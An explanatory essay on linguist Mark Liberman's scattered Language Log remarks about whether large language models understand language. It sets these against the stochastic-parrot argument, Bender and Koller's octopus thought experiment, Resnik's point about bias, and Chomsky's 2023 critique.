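# Mark Liberman's views on whether large language models understand language

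## Who is Mark Liberman, and what is the dispute about understanding?

Mark Liberman is a linguist at the University of Pennsylvania who works mainly on phonetics (the study of speech sounds) and speech technology. He directs the Linguistic Data Consortium, which collects recordings and texts and distributes them to researchers. He also writes for Language Log, a group blog about language, where he has commented, usually briefly, on large language models. These are neural networks trained on very large amounts of text to predict the next piece of text, and usually trained further to answer people. Researchers disagree sharply about whether such systems understand language. Liberman has written no treatise on the question, so readers have to piece together his view from his posts, updates and replies to readers.

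### From MIT to the Linguistic Data Consortium

Liberman studied linguistics and applied mathematics at Harvard from 1965 to 1969, served in the US Army until 1972, and earned a doctorate at MIT in 1975 with a thesis on English intonation. These dates come from his curriculum vitae, the University of Pennsylvania's *Mark Liberman*. At MIT he took courses from Noam Chomsky, the dominant linguist of the time, during a bitter feud over grammatical theory known as the linguistics wars. Liberman had returned from a tour in Vietnam in 1970, and in Language Log's *The Forever War* (February 2022) he told a reader that he too had found the academic fighting "evocative and alienating". That reaction was a large part of why he turned down a couple of academic job offers and joined an industrial research laboratory. In the same post he wrote "I'm not a syntactician or a philosopher", which is relevant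 here because philosophers tend to regard the question of understanding as theirs.

Liberman worked at AT&T Bell Laboratories for fifteen years, the last three as head of its linguistics research department, and moved to Penn in 1990. The Linguistic Data Consortium's staff page, *Mark Liberman*, gives the same dates and lists him as the consortium's director from 1992. Much of his work at Bell was practical, such as getting computers to read text aloud with tolerable intonation or to recognise speech. He also wrote about the predecessors of today's language models more than thirty years before ChatGPT, in a 1986 conference paper on "connectionist" models of language (connectionism is the older name for the neural-network approach) and a 1991 chapter on the trend towards statistical models.

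The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Mark Liberman* lists him as a founder of Language Log, which began in 2003. The consortium, a larger undertaking, has distributed more than 120,000 copies of over 2,000 databases, in 91 languages, to more than 3,600 organisations, according to ETHW's *Mark Yoffe Liberman*, a biography on a site for the history of engineering.

### Shared data and a score

Mark Liberman is a phonetician who has spent decades distributing data. In *Language resources, intelligence, and community*, a talk given in Beijing, Liberman (2018) explained the reasons for this work through the history of artificial intelligence. From about 1950 to the mid-1980s, researchers in the field tried to build language systems out of hand-written facts and rules of logic. Liberman said this approach "made a lot of sense" but unfortunately did not work. After about three decades, most of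 its funders decided they were wasting their money. John Pierce, who had managed the teams that invented the transistor, accused the field of relying on "glamour" and "deceit".

When the US government began funding language technology again in the mid-1980s, its programme managers wanted protection against both, so they adopted the "common task" method. Before work begins, the organisers publish a detailed task definition and an evaluation plan. A neutral body, the US standards agency NIST, writes and publishes the scoring software. All participants get the same training data and some test data to practise on, while the organisers hold back a final test set for periodic public evaluations. Afterwards, the participants must explain their methods to the sponsor and to one another.

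Many researchers disliked this and compared it to being back in first grade. Liberman attributes its success partly to money, since funders could now see progress from year to year, and partly to habits. Because the scoring was automatic and public, people who had objected to a test twice a year "began testing themselves every hour". Common tasks also changed what researchers built because they rewarded statistical learning. Speech and text are full of ambiguity, so a program often has to guess which reading is right, and one that has learned the odds from a lot of data guesses better than one working from rules. Statistical learning needed more shared data, which the consortium provided.

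One episode from speech recognition shows how such a test treats a bold claim. The standard score is the word error rate. The scorer compares the machine's transcript with a reference transcript, counts the words the machine got wrong (substitutions, S), left out (deletions, D) and added (insertions, I), and divides by the number of words in the reference, N:

WER = (S + D + I) / N

If the speaker said "I think it was the other one" and the machine wrote "I think it is other one", the transcript has one substitution and one deletion in seven words, an error rate of about 29%.

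In October 2016 a team at Microsoft announced that its system had reached human parity in transcribing recorded telephone conversations. Xiong, Droppo and colleagues (2016), in *Achieving Human Parity in Conversational Speech Recognition*, used a NIST test with two parts: Switchboard, where strangers discuss a set topic, and CallHome, where friends and relatives talk about whatever they like. The usually quoted human error rate for this kind of speech was 4%, but it came from a "personal communication" that nobody could trace. So the team added the test recordings, without comment, to the weekly workload of a commercial transcription firm. The professionals' error rates were 5.9% on Switchboard and 11.3% on CallHome, compared with 5.8% and 11.0% for Microsoft's system.

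On a Switchboard test of roughly 21,400 words, a tenth of a percentage point is about twenty words. That is a small margin for claiming "human parity", and the human error rate, which IBM doubted, was the easiest part of the claim to question. For *English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition by Humans and Machines*, Saon, Kurata and colleagues (2017) had three transcribers listen to the same recordings several times and a fourth check the results. After checking, all three made fewer errors than Microsoft's system on Switchboard, and the best had an error rate of 5.1%. On CallHome, the same transcriber's error rate was 6.8%, against 10.3% for IBM's own new system.

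IBM's team also attributed the machines' better results on Switchboard to their familiarity with the speakers. Of the 40 speakers in that part of the test, 36 also appeared in the training data, and the systems were good at memorising how particular people talk. IBM trained its system on nearly 2,000 hours of speech, only 15 of which came from CallHome. Later in 2017 Microsoft accepted 5.1% as the human error rate and reported that its system had now reached that too.

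Both human measurements were reasonable. Microsoft measured what a professional delivers on an ordinary working day, and IBM came closer to measuring what a careful listener can do. Because both used the same scoring rules and the same recordings, which the Linguistic Data Consortium had released, IBM could show within five months how much of "parity" depended on the choice of humans and how much on familiar voices. The IEEE, the engineers' professional body, gave Liberman an award in 2017 for "robust, replicable, and data-driven" work, and this comparison illustrates those qualities.

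A speech recogniser could transcribe a telephone call perfectly and be unable to answer any questions about it, and few people thought that such systems understood anything. Language models do answer such questions, which makes it harder to dismiss the claim that they understand language.

### How a language model is trained

The first stage, pretraining, needs only text. Software cuts the text into tokens, which are words or parts of words. Keller and Eisenmann (2026), in *Understanding Large Language Models*, give the example of "unhappiness", which one common scheme splits into "un", "h" and "appiness". The model turns each token into a long list of numbers called a vector, then adjusts that vector based on the tokens before it. The vector for "bat" may start with features of both the animal and the sports equipment, and lose the animal ones if "baseball" came earlier. Finally, the model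 gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next.

During training, the correct next token is already in the text. If the model gave that token a probability p, its penalty is −log p, which is about 0.7 when p is one half and about 4.6 when p is one in a hundred. The training procedure adjusts the model's billions of internal numbers to make the penalty slightly smaller, and repeats this over an enormous quantity of text. Nobody gives the model rules of grammar or tells it what a word refers to.

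The result is a "base model", which continues whatever text it gets. Developers then train it on example instructions paired with suitable responses. Next, in reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate or rank the model's outputs, and another round of training makes the preferred kind of answer more likely. Many recent models are also trained to write out intermediate steps before answering a hard problem. Many of the strongest models now take in images and sound as well as text.

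These later stages matter more than the phrase "next-word predictor" suggests. The psychologist Lupyan (2025), in *Large language models have learned to use language*, points out that base models know a great deal but are "lousy conversationalists". The public ignored GPT-3 but was astonished by ChatGPT, its fine-tuned descendant. In his preliminary tests, base models could produce an implausible sentence such as "A cat barks at the dog" but struggled to produce a meaningless one. They seemed to gain that ability through fine-tuning, even on a small dataset with no examples of grammatical judgement. The tests were informal and I would not rely on them much, but they suggest that anyone making a claim about what "language models" can do should specify which stage of training they mean.

 

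### Four things that "understanding" may mean

People who argue about whether models understand language often have different abilities in mind. *Dissociating language and thought in large language models* (Mahowald, Ivanova and colleagues, 2024) gives the example "The dogs in my bedroom are asleep".

Grammatical competence is knowing that the verb in "the dogs in my bedroom are asleep" must be "are", because it agrees with "dogs" and not with the nearer noun "bedroom". A short program with a list of plural nouns could get this right with no other information about dogs. Grasp of word meaning is knowing that "asleep" rules out "awake" and that a dog is an animal. A good thesaurus records some of this but cannot build a sentence. Connection to the world links the words to particular dogs in a particular room, so that looking through the door would settle whether the sentence is true. A camera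 with a motion detector has a crude link of this kind to the dogs but no language. Reasoning is getting from "the dogs in my bedroom are asleep" and "Rex is one of them" to "Rex is asleep". A logic program does this without fail, even if every noun is replaced with a nonsense word.

Mahowald and colleagues make a coarser distinction between formal linguistic competence, which is knowing the rules and patterns of a language, and functional competence, which is using the language to get things done in the world. Functional competence draws on reasoning, factual knowledge, keeping track of a situation and a sense of what other people think. Word meaning is partly a matter of formal competence, since a speaker has to know roughly what words mean to know where they can go in a sentence.

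They separate the two because of evidence from the brain. The areas that respond when people read or hear sentences don't respond when the same people do arithmetic or follow a logical argument. People with global aphasia, who have lost almost all their language, may still be able to play chess and work out causes and effects. So it is a mistake to infer good thinking from good language, or to conclude from a model's bad reasoning that it has not learned the language. This evidence shows that the abilities can be separate, though it doesn't prove that a machine must divide the work as the brain does.

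### Where the dispute stands

*The debate over understanding in AI's large language models* (Mitchell and Krakauer, 2023) describes a 2022 survey that asked language-processing researchers whether some model trained only on text could, given enough data and computing power, "understand natural language in some nontrivial sense." Of the 480 who responded, 51% agreed and 49% disagreed. The question was about what was possible in principle, not what any existing model did, and respondents had to decide for themselves what "nontrivial" meant. Someone thinking of word meaning and someone thinking of sleeping dogs could therefore have given opposite answers without disagreeing.

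Little dispute remains about whether models can handle grammar, at least in English. In 2024, Mahowald and colleagues judged them close to human level, and Lupyan cites work in which GPT-4 did better than people at judging whether sentences were grammatical by the usual norms. Some linguists still object that models do not represent structure the way these linguists' theories say they should, and Lupyan replies that his five-year-old cannot draw a parse tree either.

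Models have improved fastest at reasoning. Mitchell and Krakauer describe an early model, BERT, that came close to human scores on a test of understanding arguments. Other researchers then found that words such as "not" hinted at many of the answers, and when they removed those clues, BERT's score fell to roughly chance. As with Switchboard, the good score had rested partly on an accident of the test. In 2024 Mahowald and colleagues could still call models' functional competence patchy. Keller and Eisenmann note that a year later models were performing at gold-medal level on the problems of the International Mathematical Olympiad. Small verbal clues like the ones BERT relied on do little to explain that performance.

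When a model gets a puzzle wrong, it can be hard to tell which ability has failed. Keller and Eisenmann describe a puzzle in which someone finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate". A reader who can keep track of beliefs will say that this person expects chocolate. When a researcher made the bag transparent, GPT-3.5 often missed that the person could now see the popcorn, and the researcher concluded that the model probably did not understand other minds. Later work found that many such errors went away once the text explained what a transparent bag lets a person see, so much of the trouble lay in the model's knowledge of bags rather than its reasoning about beliefs.

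The persistent disagreement is about how meaning relates to the world. Mitchell and Krakauer give the sceptics' example of a tickle, a word that a model can use without ever having felt the sensation. *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models* (2025) argues more generally that models learn patterns in human language about the world, not patterns in the world itself. This is close to the 2021 "stochastic parrot" argument that a model joins words by probability without reference to meaning.

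*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) collects the replies. One is that much of a concept's meaning lies in its relations to other concepts. Nobody has touched a prime number or seen justice, and text contains the relations that give such words their meaning. Another is that people can refer to the Andromeda galaxy without any contact with it, because they belong to a community that uses the name. The first reply works better for abstract terms like "prime number" than for words for physical sensations like "tickle". The second assumes that a model can belong to that community, which a sceptic will not accept.

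In a third reply, the computer scientist Ellie Pavlick says researchers should test whether the models' internal representations have the structure that contact with the world is supposed to provide. That would make at least part of the dispute measurable, but it would not satisfy everyone. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) grants that models write fluent and informative text, but argues that words mean something on a given occasion only if a speaker intends something by them, and that models have no such intentions. Anyone who accepts both premises can deny that a model has said anything, even if it passes every test of grammar and reasoning.

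## Does Liberman think word patterns can yield meaning?

Liberman told a reader in December 2022 that systems like ChatGPT contain no explicit model of meaning. About ten weeks later he wrote that they bear out an old claim that syntax, and perhaps meaning too, emerges from patterns in text. Both remarks are relevant to the stochastic parrot argument, which he has written two posts about without saying whether he accepts it.

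### The argument from form

The fullest statement of the argument is a year older than the parrot. Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU* (natural language understanding), define "form" as anything observable about language, such as marks on a page, bytes in a file or movements of the mouth and hands. "Meaning" is a relation between form and something outside language:

M ⊆ E × I

E is the set of expressions, and I is the set of communicative intents, the things speakers want to get across. M contains every pair of an expression and an intent it can serve. Understanding an expression means working out the intent from it, as when someone hears "Open the window!" and realizes that the speaker wants the window open. Bender and Koller also allow for conventional meaning, the part of meaning that stays the same in every context. Conventional meaning must also connect with something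 outside language, because people must be able to check it against the world or a model of it.

Given these definitions, the argument is short:

1. Meaning relates linguistic form to something that is not language.
2. Nobody can learn such a relation from examples of form alone.
3. A language model's training data contain only form.
4. So a language model cannot learn meaning, however much text it gets.

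Only the second premise needs defending, and Bender and Koller do so with a story. Two English speakers, A and B, live on separate desert islands and send each other messages through an underwater cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and has never seen anything on land, but it is very good at statistics and learns to predict B's replies. One day it cuts the cable and starts answering A itself. It manages small talk well, and when A describes a coconut catapult she has invented, it can reply "Cool idea, great job!" because B used to say similar things. Then a bear chases A, and she asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks. The octopus can't help because it has no idea what a bear or a stick is. Bender and Koller conclude that its earlier replies seemed meaningful because A supplied the meaning.

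Bender and Koller typed A's plea into a public demonstration of GPT-2, an early model from OpenAI. The model produced "You're not going to get away with this!"

In a second thought experiment, this time without an emergency, a model learns from all the Java code on GitHub, a site where programmers share their work, but never sees what any program does when it runs. Someone then asks it to execute a program. Bender and Koller agree that this is unfair, and say that is their point, since the training data lack what the test asks for. Colleagues objected that the code on GitHub includes unit tests, which specify what output a piece of code should give for a particular input. Bender and Koller accepted that a learner could conceivably get the meaning of Java from these, provided its developers had equipped it to recognise and interpret them. But a model that learned to use unit tests without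 such help would have got some of Java's meaning from text alone. English has rough equivalents, such as repair manuals that describe what to do and what will happen next.

They also considered translation programs that learn from separate texts in two languages, with no translated pairs. They wrote that if these programs ever matched those trained on real translations, the result would seem to contradict their conclusion, or it might instead show that accurate translation does not require understanding. The second interpretation makes it hard to see what result could count against them. They predict that a system trained only on form will fail a sensitive enough test, and they also define meaning in a way that no test can overturn.

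The prediction now looks wrong. According to Bender's University of Washington class slides, *Linguistic semantics and NLP*, one of her students had pointed out by 2023 that GPT-4 gave more appropriate answers about the bear. According to *Hunting undead stochastic parrots*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, the 2020 paper claimed that no "pure" language model could even complete "Three plus five equals".

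Today's chatbots, however, are not pure language models in that sense. Many learn from images, and their developers also train them on people's ratings of their answers. Bender and Koller say that a system might learn some meaning from photographs, or from dialogues marked to show whether they succeeded, and a human rating is much like such a mark. Their argument therefore does not straightforwardly apply to GPT-4, so GPT-4's better answers do not straightforwardly refute it.

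### What the parrot added

*On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021) adopted this conclusion and added an explanation of why people are fooled. Most of the paper is about other subjects, such as the energy that large models use and the prejudices in their training data. On meaning, it cites evidence that models like BERT had done well on tests of understanding by exploiting accidental clues, and it repeats that the training data contain only form. It argues that people interpret any text in a language they know by imagining who wrote it and what that person wanted, even when no such person exists. According to the paper, a model's text has no intent behind it, no model of the world and no model of the reader. Readers therefore supply the coherence themselves, while the model only stitches words together by probability "without any reference to meaning".

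This is stronger than the 2020 version, which granted that BERT had "probably learned something about meaning". It also relies on a doubtful inference from a model's training data to what the model contains. The authors write that a model's text cannot rest on a model of the world or of the reader because the training data "never included sharing thoughts with a listener". But a learner may represent something its data never show directly if doing so improves its predictions. A written record of a chess game lists only moves, yet a program that tracked the pieces' positions would predict the next move better than one that did not. Researchers have to look inside a language model to find out whether it does anything similar.

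Salvaggio (2026), in *🎯🦜*, calls the parrot "an increasingly contested analogy" and notes that Bender and her co-author Margaret Mitchell both published updates on it in 2026. Bender's general view of the technology has not softened. In January 2026, Bender (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, listed language models among "synthetic media generating machines".

### Liberman's two posts about the parrot

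Liberman first mentioned the paper in June 2021 because Google had pushed out Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, who led its Ethical AI group, after a dispute over whether they could publish it. In the Language Log post *Stochastic parrots*, he called the paper "so bland and uncontroversial" that he could not see why approving it would have caused Google any real problem. At best, he thought, the company had accidentally hurt itself.

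Liberman did not mention the argument about meaning. Taken literally, "uncontroversial" would cover it, but language researchers split almost evenly on a related question in a survey the following year. Liberman was judging whether a company had good reason to block a paper that mostly reviewed earlier work, so his remark is poor evidence that he agreed with its account of meaning.

The June 2024 post, Language Log's *Stochastic parrots extended*, is mostly a long quotation from the computational linguist Philip Resnik, who argues that harmful bias is inevitable in large language models as people now design them. He starts with three statistically true statements about nurses: they work in healthcare, they are likely to wear blue at work, and they are likely to wear a dress on formal occasions. The first is part of what "nurse" means, so denying it of a nurse would be a contradiction. The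 second just happens to be true, and nobody minds if a person or a program uses it. The third also happens to be true, but a party guest who used it to guess that the women in dresses were likelier to be nurses than the men in suits would give offence. Resnik claims that a language model has no basis for telling these kinds of statement apart.

A small invented example shows why he thinks so. Suppose someone counts how often three words occur near "hospital" and near "theater":

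| | near "hospital" | near "theater" |
|---|---|---|
| nurse | 8 | 1 |
| surgeon | 6 | 2 |
| actor | 1 | 9 |

Each row can be drawn as an arrow. The arrow for "nurse" goes 8 steps across and 1 up. Cosine similarity measures how close two arrows are to pointing in the same direction. With counts like these, it ranges from 0, for words that share no contexts, to 1, for words that appear across the contexts in the same proportions.

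cos(nurse, surgeon) = (8×6 + 1×2) / (√65 × √40) ≈ 0.98

cos(nurse, actor) = (8×1 + 1×9) / (√65 × √82) ≈ 0.23

Six numbers are enough to put nurses close to surgeons and far from actors, although the calculation uses no information about what a hospital is. The result is still crude. John Swindle, a reader of Liberman's post, pointed out that "nurse" may also occur near "operating theater", and the table would count that together with theaters that stage plays.

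If we add a third column for occurrences near "she", again with invented numbers (9 for "nurse" and 2 for "surgeon"), the similarity of the two words falls from 0.98 to about 0.85. Part of the difference between "nurse" and "surgeon" now reflects who has tended to get which job. The numbers don't distinguish the "hospital" column, which reflects what a nurse is, from the "she" column, which reflects a social fact that could change.

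Resnik is plainly right about a table like this. His argument is weaker for a model that learns from whole sentences, because people write about these things differently. They write "male nurse" without contradiction, but would have to explain themselves if they wrote about a nurse with no connection to caring for anyone. They also argue in print about which assumptions are sexist. These are patterns in text too, so a good enough learner could pick them up, though it might not use them when it sorts job applications.

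In the comments under the post, Philip Taylor, a regular commenter, objected that at a party of nurses and surgeons it is reasonable to think a given woman is probably a nurse. He cited British figures, according to which 91% of nurses and midwives are women and male consultant surgeons outnumber female ones by about eight to one. Resnik agreed that this was a subtler point than drawing conclusions about what is true of an individual, and tentatively suggested a refinement. A bank could estimate the chance that an applicant will default from group membership alone, Pr(default | G), or from group membership and everything else it knows about the person, Pr(default | G, A, B, C). A bank that uses only G treats the group as all that matters. That may be acceptable for "wears blue to work", but it isn't for other groups. Resnik said he had not finished thinking this through. By this stage the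 discussion was mostly about which statistics people should act on, rather than about meaning.

In the post, Liberman introduces the quotations, lists related posts, and adds one sentence of his own, saying that Resnik's argument extends ideas "implicit in" the parrots paper. This is a fair description of what they say about bias, since both papers hold that a model absorbs whatever associations its training text contains. But the two papers differ on meaning. Resnik says that "nurse" occurs near "hospital" because of what the word means, so on his account word patterns carry meaning, and his objection is that they carry prejudice in the same form. Liberman does not say whether he agrees with either view of meaning.

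### "No explicit 'semantic' model"

His replies to readers are more revealing than either post. In December 2022, shortly after ChatGPT's release, Language Log's *Alexa down, ChatGPT up?* quoted the AI critic Gary Marcus on why such models were not yet running people's homes. One reason was that they produce words, and somebody would have to build another system to turn the words into actions. This surprised Taylor, who would have expected a language model to have "an internal model of the semantics" of a sentence it was about to produce, which engineers could pass on to a robot.

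Liberman replied on 8 December, "You would have been wrong." He explained that these systems are very large networks of matrix multiplications with simple non-linear steps in between. He said that "no explicit 'semantic' model is involved" and that everything depends on which words, letters or sounds occur together.

This is correct as a description of the engineering, since OpenAI's programmers did not write a component to hold the meanings of sentences. But Taylor had asked about an internal model, which could have developed during training, and Liberman ruled out only an explicit one. The next day another reader, GH, pointed out that ChatGPT could already write computer code on request, so turning its words into actions might only require running the code. Today's software agents work in much this way, without the separate semantic component that Taylor had imagined.

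The other remark comes from Language Log's *Bing gets weird* (2023). Microsoft had added a model related to ChatGPT to its search engine, and users were reporting conversations that looked like emotional breakdowns. Liberman wondered what the training data had been, given that such systems "just spin out word sequences that their training estimates to be probable".

A reader called Haamu found this dismissive and suggested "probable *and preferable*", since human trainers had ranked the model's answers. Haamu also described a two-hour conversation in which ChatGPT helped plan a book around four main concepts. It kept track of what "the four points" referred to, suggested a fifth, and went back without prompting to improve an earlier answer. Haamu concluded that the developers had supplemented ordinary text prediction with rules about what the system may say and an awareness of context quite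 unlike that of older programs.

Liberman wrote in an update to the post that Haamu had made "some good points". He agreed that the system's refusals suggested an extra "just say no" layer. He did not know whether a separate system or a bigger and more elaborate neural network handled context, but he bet on the network. That was a good bet, because the transformer, the network design behind these models, handles nearby and distant words alike, as another reader, Eric Ringger, explained. Liberman did not discuss Haamu's word "preferable", but the OpenAI description he had quoted in the post, which says that trainers ranked alternative answers, supports Haamu on that point.

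His bet also partly reveals his view of understanding. Haamu was impressed that the program seemed to follow the ideas in a long conversation, and Liberman thought that enough general-purpose machinery could produce that effect.

### Harris and two senses of "emergent"

Two other readers, Rick Rubenstein and Phil H, had praised the new models' grammar. In a second update to the Bing post, Liberman called this "basically the fulfillment" of what Zellig Harris had claimed in the 1950s. As Liberman puts it, Harris held that syntax "(and semantics, and pragmatics)" emerges from the right mathematical analysis of very large amounts of text. Pragmatics is the study of how people use context to convey more than the literal meaning of their words.

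Harris was an American linguist known for distributional analysis, which describes words and structures by the contexts in which they occur. The table of nurses and actors is a small example. In a comment on the December post, the reader Bill Benzon traced the basic principle to Warren Weaver's 1949 memo on translation and noted that Gerard Salton had used it to find documents in the 1970s. Liberman added that Harris had underestimated how much text the method would need and had very different mathematics in mind. He also acknowledged that children learn from far less text. Even so, he saw ChatGPT as "just another example of how quantity can turn into quality", not as a new approach.

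Liberman did not withdraw his December remark, and it is compatible with what he said in February. In December he was describing what engineers had built, which included no semantic component. His February remark was about what can come out of analysing text, and "emergent" implies that nobody put it there by hand. For an admirer of Harris, saying that a system runs on patterns of co-occurrence is not a criticism, because Harris expected to find the structure of language in those patterns.

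Liberman's tone did change, though. In December he cited co-occurrence to show why a reader was wrong to expect any internal semantics, and anyone who read only that reply would probably think he accepted the "stochastic parrot" view. The simplest explanation is that readers had asked him different questions, one about how the system was built and the other about what it could do. ChatGPT may also have impressed him over the next ten weeks.

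In the February remark, Liberman clearly thought that the models had supported Harris's claim about syntax, but it is less clear whether he thought they had supported his claim about meaning. The readers had praised the models' grammar, and semantics and pragmatics appear only in brackets, as part of what Harris had claimed.

AI researchers also use "emergent" for abilities that small models lack and that appear abruptly in larger ones. This sense concerns how ability changes with model size, whereas Harris's claim was about where linguistic structure comes from. A model could learn grammar from text at a steady rate and still support his claim. An abrupt jump may also come from how researchers score answers. Suppose a correct answer is ten tokens long and a model gets each token right with probability p, independently of the others. The chance of a perfect answer is then p¹⁰. If p rises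 from 0.5 to 0.8 and then to 0.95, that chance rises from about 0.1% to 11% to 60%. A researcher who counts only perfect answers will see an ability appear suddenly, even though accuracy on each token grew in modest steps.

Liberman's phrase about quantity and quality meant that ChatGPT had gained its abilities by doing more of what earlier models did, though it sounds like a claim about sudden jumps. Phil H had offered something like evidence for such a jump when he wrote that GPT-2 still produced many ill-formed sentences, while GPT-3 seemed to produce no more than a person does. Two models, however, are too few to show whether the improvement was sudden.

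How much this makes him disagree with Bender and Koller depends on what "semantics" covers. They accept that a network can learn from text which words are similar, and perhaps diagrams of who did what to whom in a sentence, but they refuse to call this meaning because it isn't linked to anything outside language. Liberman could agree with this and still think that Harris was right. The 2021 description of the parrot is harder for him to accept. If he meant the words in brackets, he thinks that semantics can emerge from analyzing text, and he can hardly also think that a system built on such analysis works without any reference to meaning.

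## How does his position differ from Chomsky's?

Liberman's disagreement with Noam Chomsky is narrower than his view of language models suggests, and most of it predates ChatGPT. Liberman thinks these models have basically fulfilled the claim made by Zellig Harris, whose best-known student was Chomsky. If they have, Chomsky was wrong about something important, since he made his name in the 1950s partly by arguing that statistics about text could never yield the grammar of a language.

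### *The False Promise of ChatGPT*

On 8 March 2023 the New York Times printed *The False Promise of ChatGPT*, an essay Chomsky wrote with Roberts, another linguist, and Watumull, the AI director of a technology company. They contrasted the human mind with a "lumbering statistical engine for pattern matching". A child, they wrote, builds a grammar quickly and unconsciously "from minuscule data", because human genes supply an "operating system" for language. Because ChatGPT needs hundreds of terabytes of data, they argued, it must work in a completely different way.

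Chomsky and his colleagues also held that machine learning programs predict without explaining. "The apple falls" is a description, and "The apple will fall if I open my hand" is a prediction. An explanation adds that any such object would fall, and that the apple would not have fallen without gravity. They called scientific prediction without explanation "pseudoscience", even when it succeeds.

Their remaining argument about language concerns "impossible" languages, which are invented languages with rules that no human language has. One such rule makes a sentence negative by putting a particular word after the third word, whatever the third word is. According to the essay, an inborn universal grammar limits which languages people can learn, while programs like ChatGPT learn possible and impossible languages "with equal facility". If so, we learn little about English from a model's success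 with it, since the model would have done as well with a language no child could learn.

It is a little odd to criticize the same programs for being able to learn any language and for failing to learn English. The two criticisms are consistent only if models learn the surface patterns of languages without learning their underlying rules. The essay offers one grammatical example in support, "John is too stubborn to talk to". English speakers understand that other people can't get through to John, whereas in "John is too stubborn to talk to Bill", John is the one who won't talk. Chomsky and colleagues wrote that a program "may well" misread the shorter sentence by analogy with "John ate", which means that John ate something or other. The program would then take the sentence to mean that John won't talk to someone or other.

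That morning a forum user, justkevin, asked ChatGPT about the sentence and posted the answer in MetaFilter's *Contemporary AIs "differ profoundly from how humans reason"* (2023). ChatGPT replied that John is unwilling to listen to others and that his stubbornness makes him difficult or impossible to communicate with, which is the right reading. This was one trial, and Chomsky had used the sentence since the 1980s, so the model's training data may have included a linguist's explanation of it. Still, the test took only one question, and Watumull had asked ChatGPT several about the ethics of making Mars habitable for the same essay.

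Published tests of this sentence on newer models are hard to find, but models have handled stranger ones. In *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!*, Futrell and Mahowald (2026) tried a question that sceptical researchers had devised. The model had to pretend that "glart" can mean both a group of aliens and the action of pleasing, then judge whether "Glarts glarts glart glarts glarts" is grammatical. Futrell and Mahowald, who are professional linguists, weren't sure how to answer. Claude Opus 4.6 gave the answer the sceptics had intended, and added that it would change if "glart" worked like Spanish "me gusta", where the thing that pleases is the subject. Futrell and Mahowald don't generally approve of judging models by single questions like this, and better evidence exists.

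### From green ideas to cabinet keys

The "stubborn" prediction goes back to an argument Chomsky made in 1957. "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" and "Furiously sleep ideas green colorless" are both nonsense, but only the first is grammatical. Presumably nobody had ever said either, so a model that only counts which words have followed which would rate them as equally remote from English. Chomsky concluded that whether a sentence is grammatical has nothing to do with how statistically likely it is.

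Futrell and Mahowald (2025), in *How Linguistics Learned to Stop Worrying and Love the Language Models*, agree that a sentence's raw probability is a poor guide to its grammar. GPT-2 gives the ungrammatical "Snails died the old" a probability of about 2⁻⁴⁹ and the grammatical "The ancient crustaceans expired" about 2⁻⁵⁵. The bad string is 2⁶, or 64, times more probable, simply because its words are commoner. Researchers get round this by giving the model one opening and comparing two ways of continuing it:

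P(are | The keys to the cabinet) > P(is | The keys to the cabinet)

When a singular noun such as "cabinet" comes between a plural subject and its verb, a model that looked only at the nearest noun would wrongly prefer "is" to "are". In one set of sentences that test this kind of agreement, GPT-2 preferred the right verb every time after a plural subject and 79% of the time after a singular one. People get about 85% right on this task. GPT-2, which dates from 2019, had no built-in rules of agreement, so it had learned from text a pattern that depends on sentence structure. Chomsky had thought statistics could not supply such a pattern.

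Chomsky's claim that language models learn possible and impossible languages with "equal facility" also looks wrong. In a 2024 study that Futrell and Mahowald helped write, every impossible variant of English was harder for language models to learn than English itself. Bowers and Mitchell read the same results as showing a difference for only two of the variants. Futrell and Mahowald reply that this misreports the findings. They also question whether impossible languages are harder for people, because participants in a 2003 experiment learned an impossible version of Italian about as fast and as accurately as the real one. They don't claim that models share all human biases.

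### Bees, planets and prediction

Liberman does not appear to have published a reply to the 2023 essay. His remark about Harris came about three weeks before the essay, so it cannot be a reply. But in 2011 he answered an earlier version of the argument about explanation.

At an MIT symposium that year, Chomsky complained that researchers doing statistical work on language had invented a new idea of scientific success, "approximating unanalyzed data". Peter Norvig, then Google's director of research, wrote a long rebuttal, *On Chomsky and the Two Cultures of Statistical Learning*. Liberman recommended it to his readers and explained in a Language Log post, *Straw men and Bee Science*, why he broadly shared Norvig's reaction. He quoted from his own phone recording of a 2010 lecture in which Chomsky said that physicists don't find the laws of motion by filming falling leaves and running statistics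 on the film, and that nobody studies how bees communicate from a huge library of videos of bees swarming.

Liberman thought Chomsky had combined two separate arguments. One was about the goals of science, and Liberman conceded much of it. He wrote that on one reading Chomsky's words were "entirely correct", since the key motive of science is explanation and scientists often have to abstract from messy raw observations. But he thought Chomsky undervalued prediction, which is useful in itself, for example when an asteroid is approaching, and is also how people check whether a theory is right.

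The other argument was about method, and Liberman thought Chomsky was mistaken about how bees are studied. Karl von Frisch, who won a Nobel Prize for working out their "dance language", distrusted elaborate laboratory experiments. One had apparently established that bees were colour-blind, and von Frisch began his own research because he found it hard to believe that flowers were so brightly coloured for nothing. His student Martin Lindauer recorded how a single bee spent each day of a 25-day life. Liberman argued that the field's problem was too little data of this kind. In 2005 researchers glued small radar transponders to bees to see where they flew after watching a dance. They tracked 17, and Liberman suspected they would have been very happy to track thousands or millions.

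A reader, peterm, objected that Newton's theory of gravity also predicted without giving a cause. Liberman accepted this "in some sense". He guessed that Chomsky admires Newton because getting from F = ma to a planet's path is indirect and far from obvious, which makes the theory more explanatory than a curve fitted to data. On that view, explanation is a matter of degree, which weakens the essay's sharp distinction between thinking and mere prediction. But it doesn't justify treating ChatGPT as a theory of English, because although ChatGPT's billions of numbers predict English very well, nobody can see a principle in them as they can in F = ma.

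In Language Log's *Norvig channels Shannon contra Chomsky* (2011), Liberman compared statistical methods to the microscope and telescope, and wrote that they were "wonderful new tools" for the science of language but no replacement for it. He recalled being puzzled in the 1970s and 1980s by a belief, common among MIT's linguists and AI researchers, that "counting higher than one was a sign of error". By 2011 the fashion had reversed. Liberman wrote that he didn't "assume that 'unfashionable' means 'wrong'", and he sympathized with the people still working with symbols and meanings.

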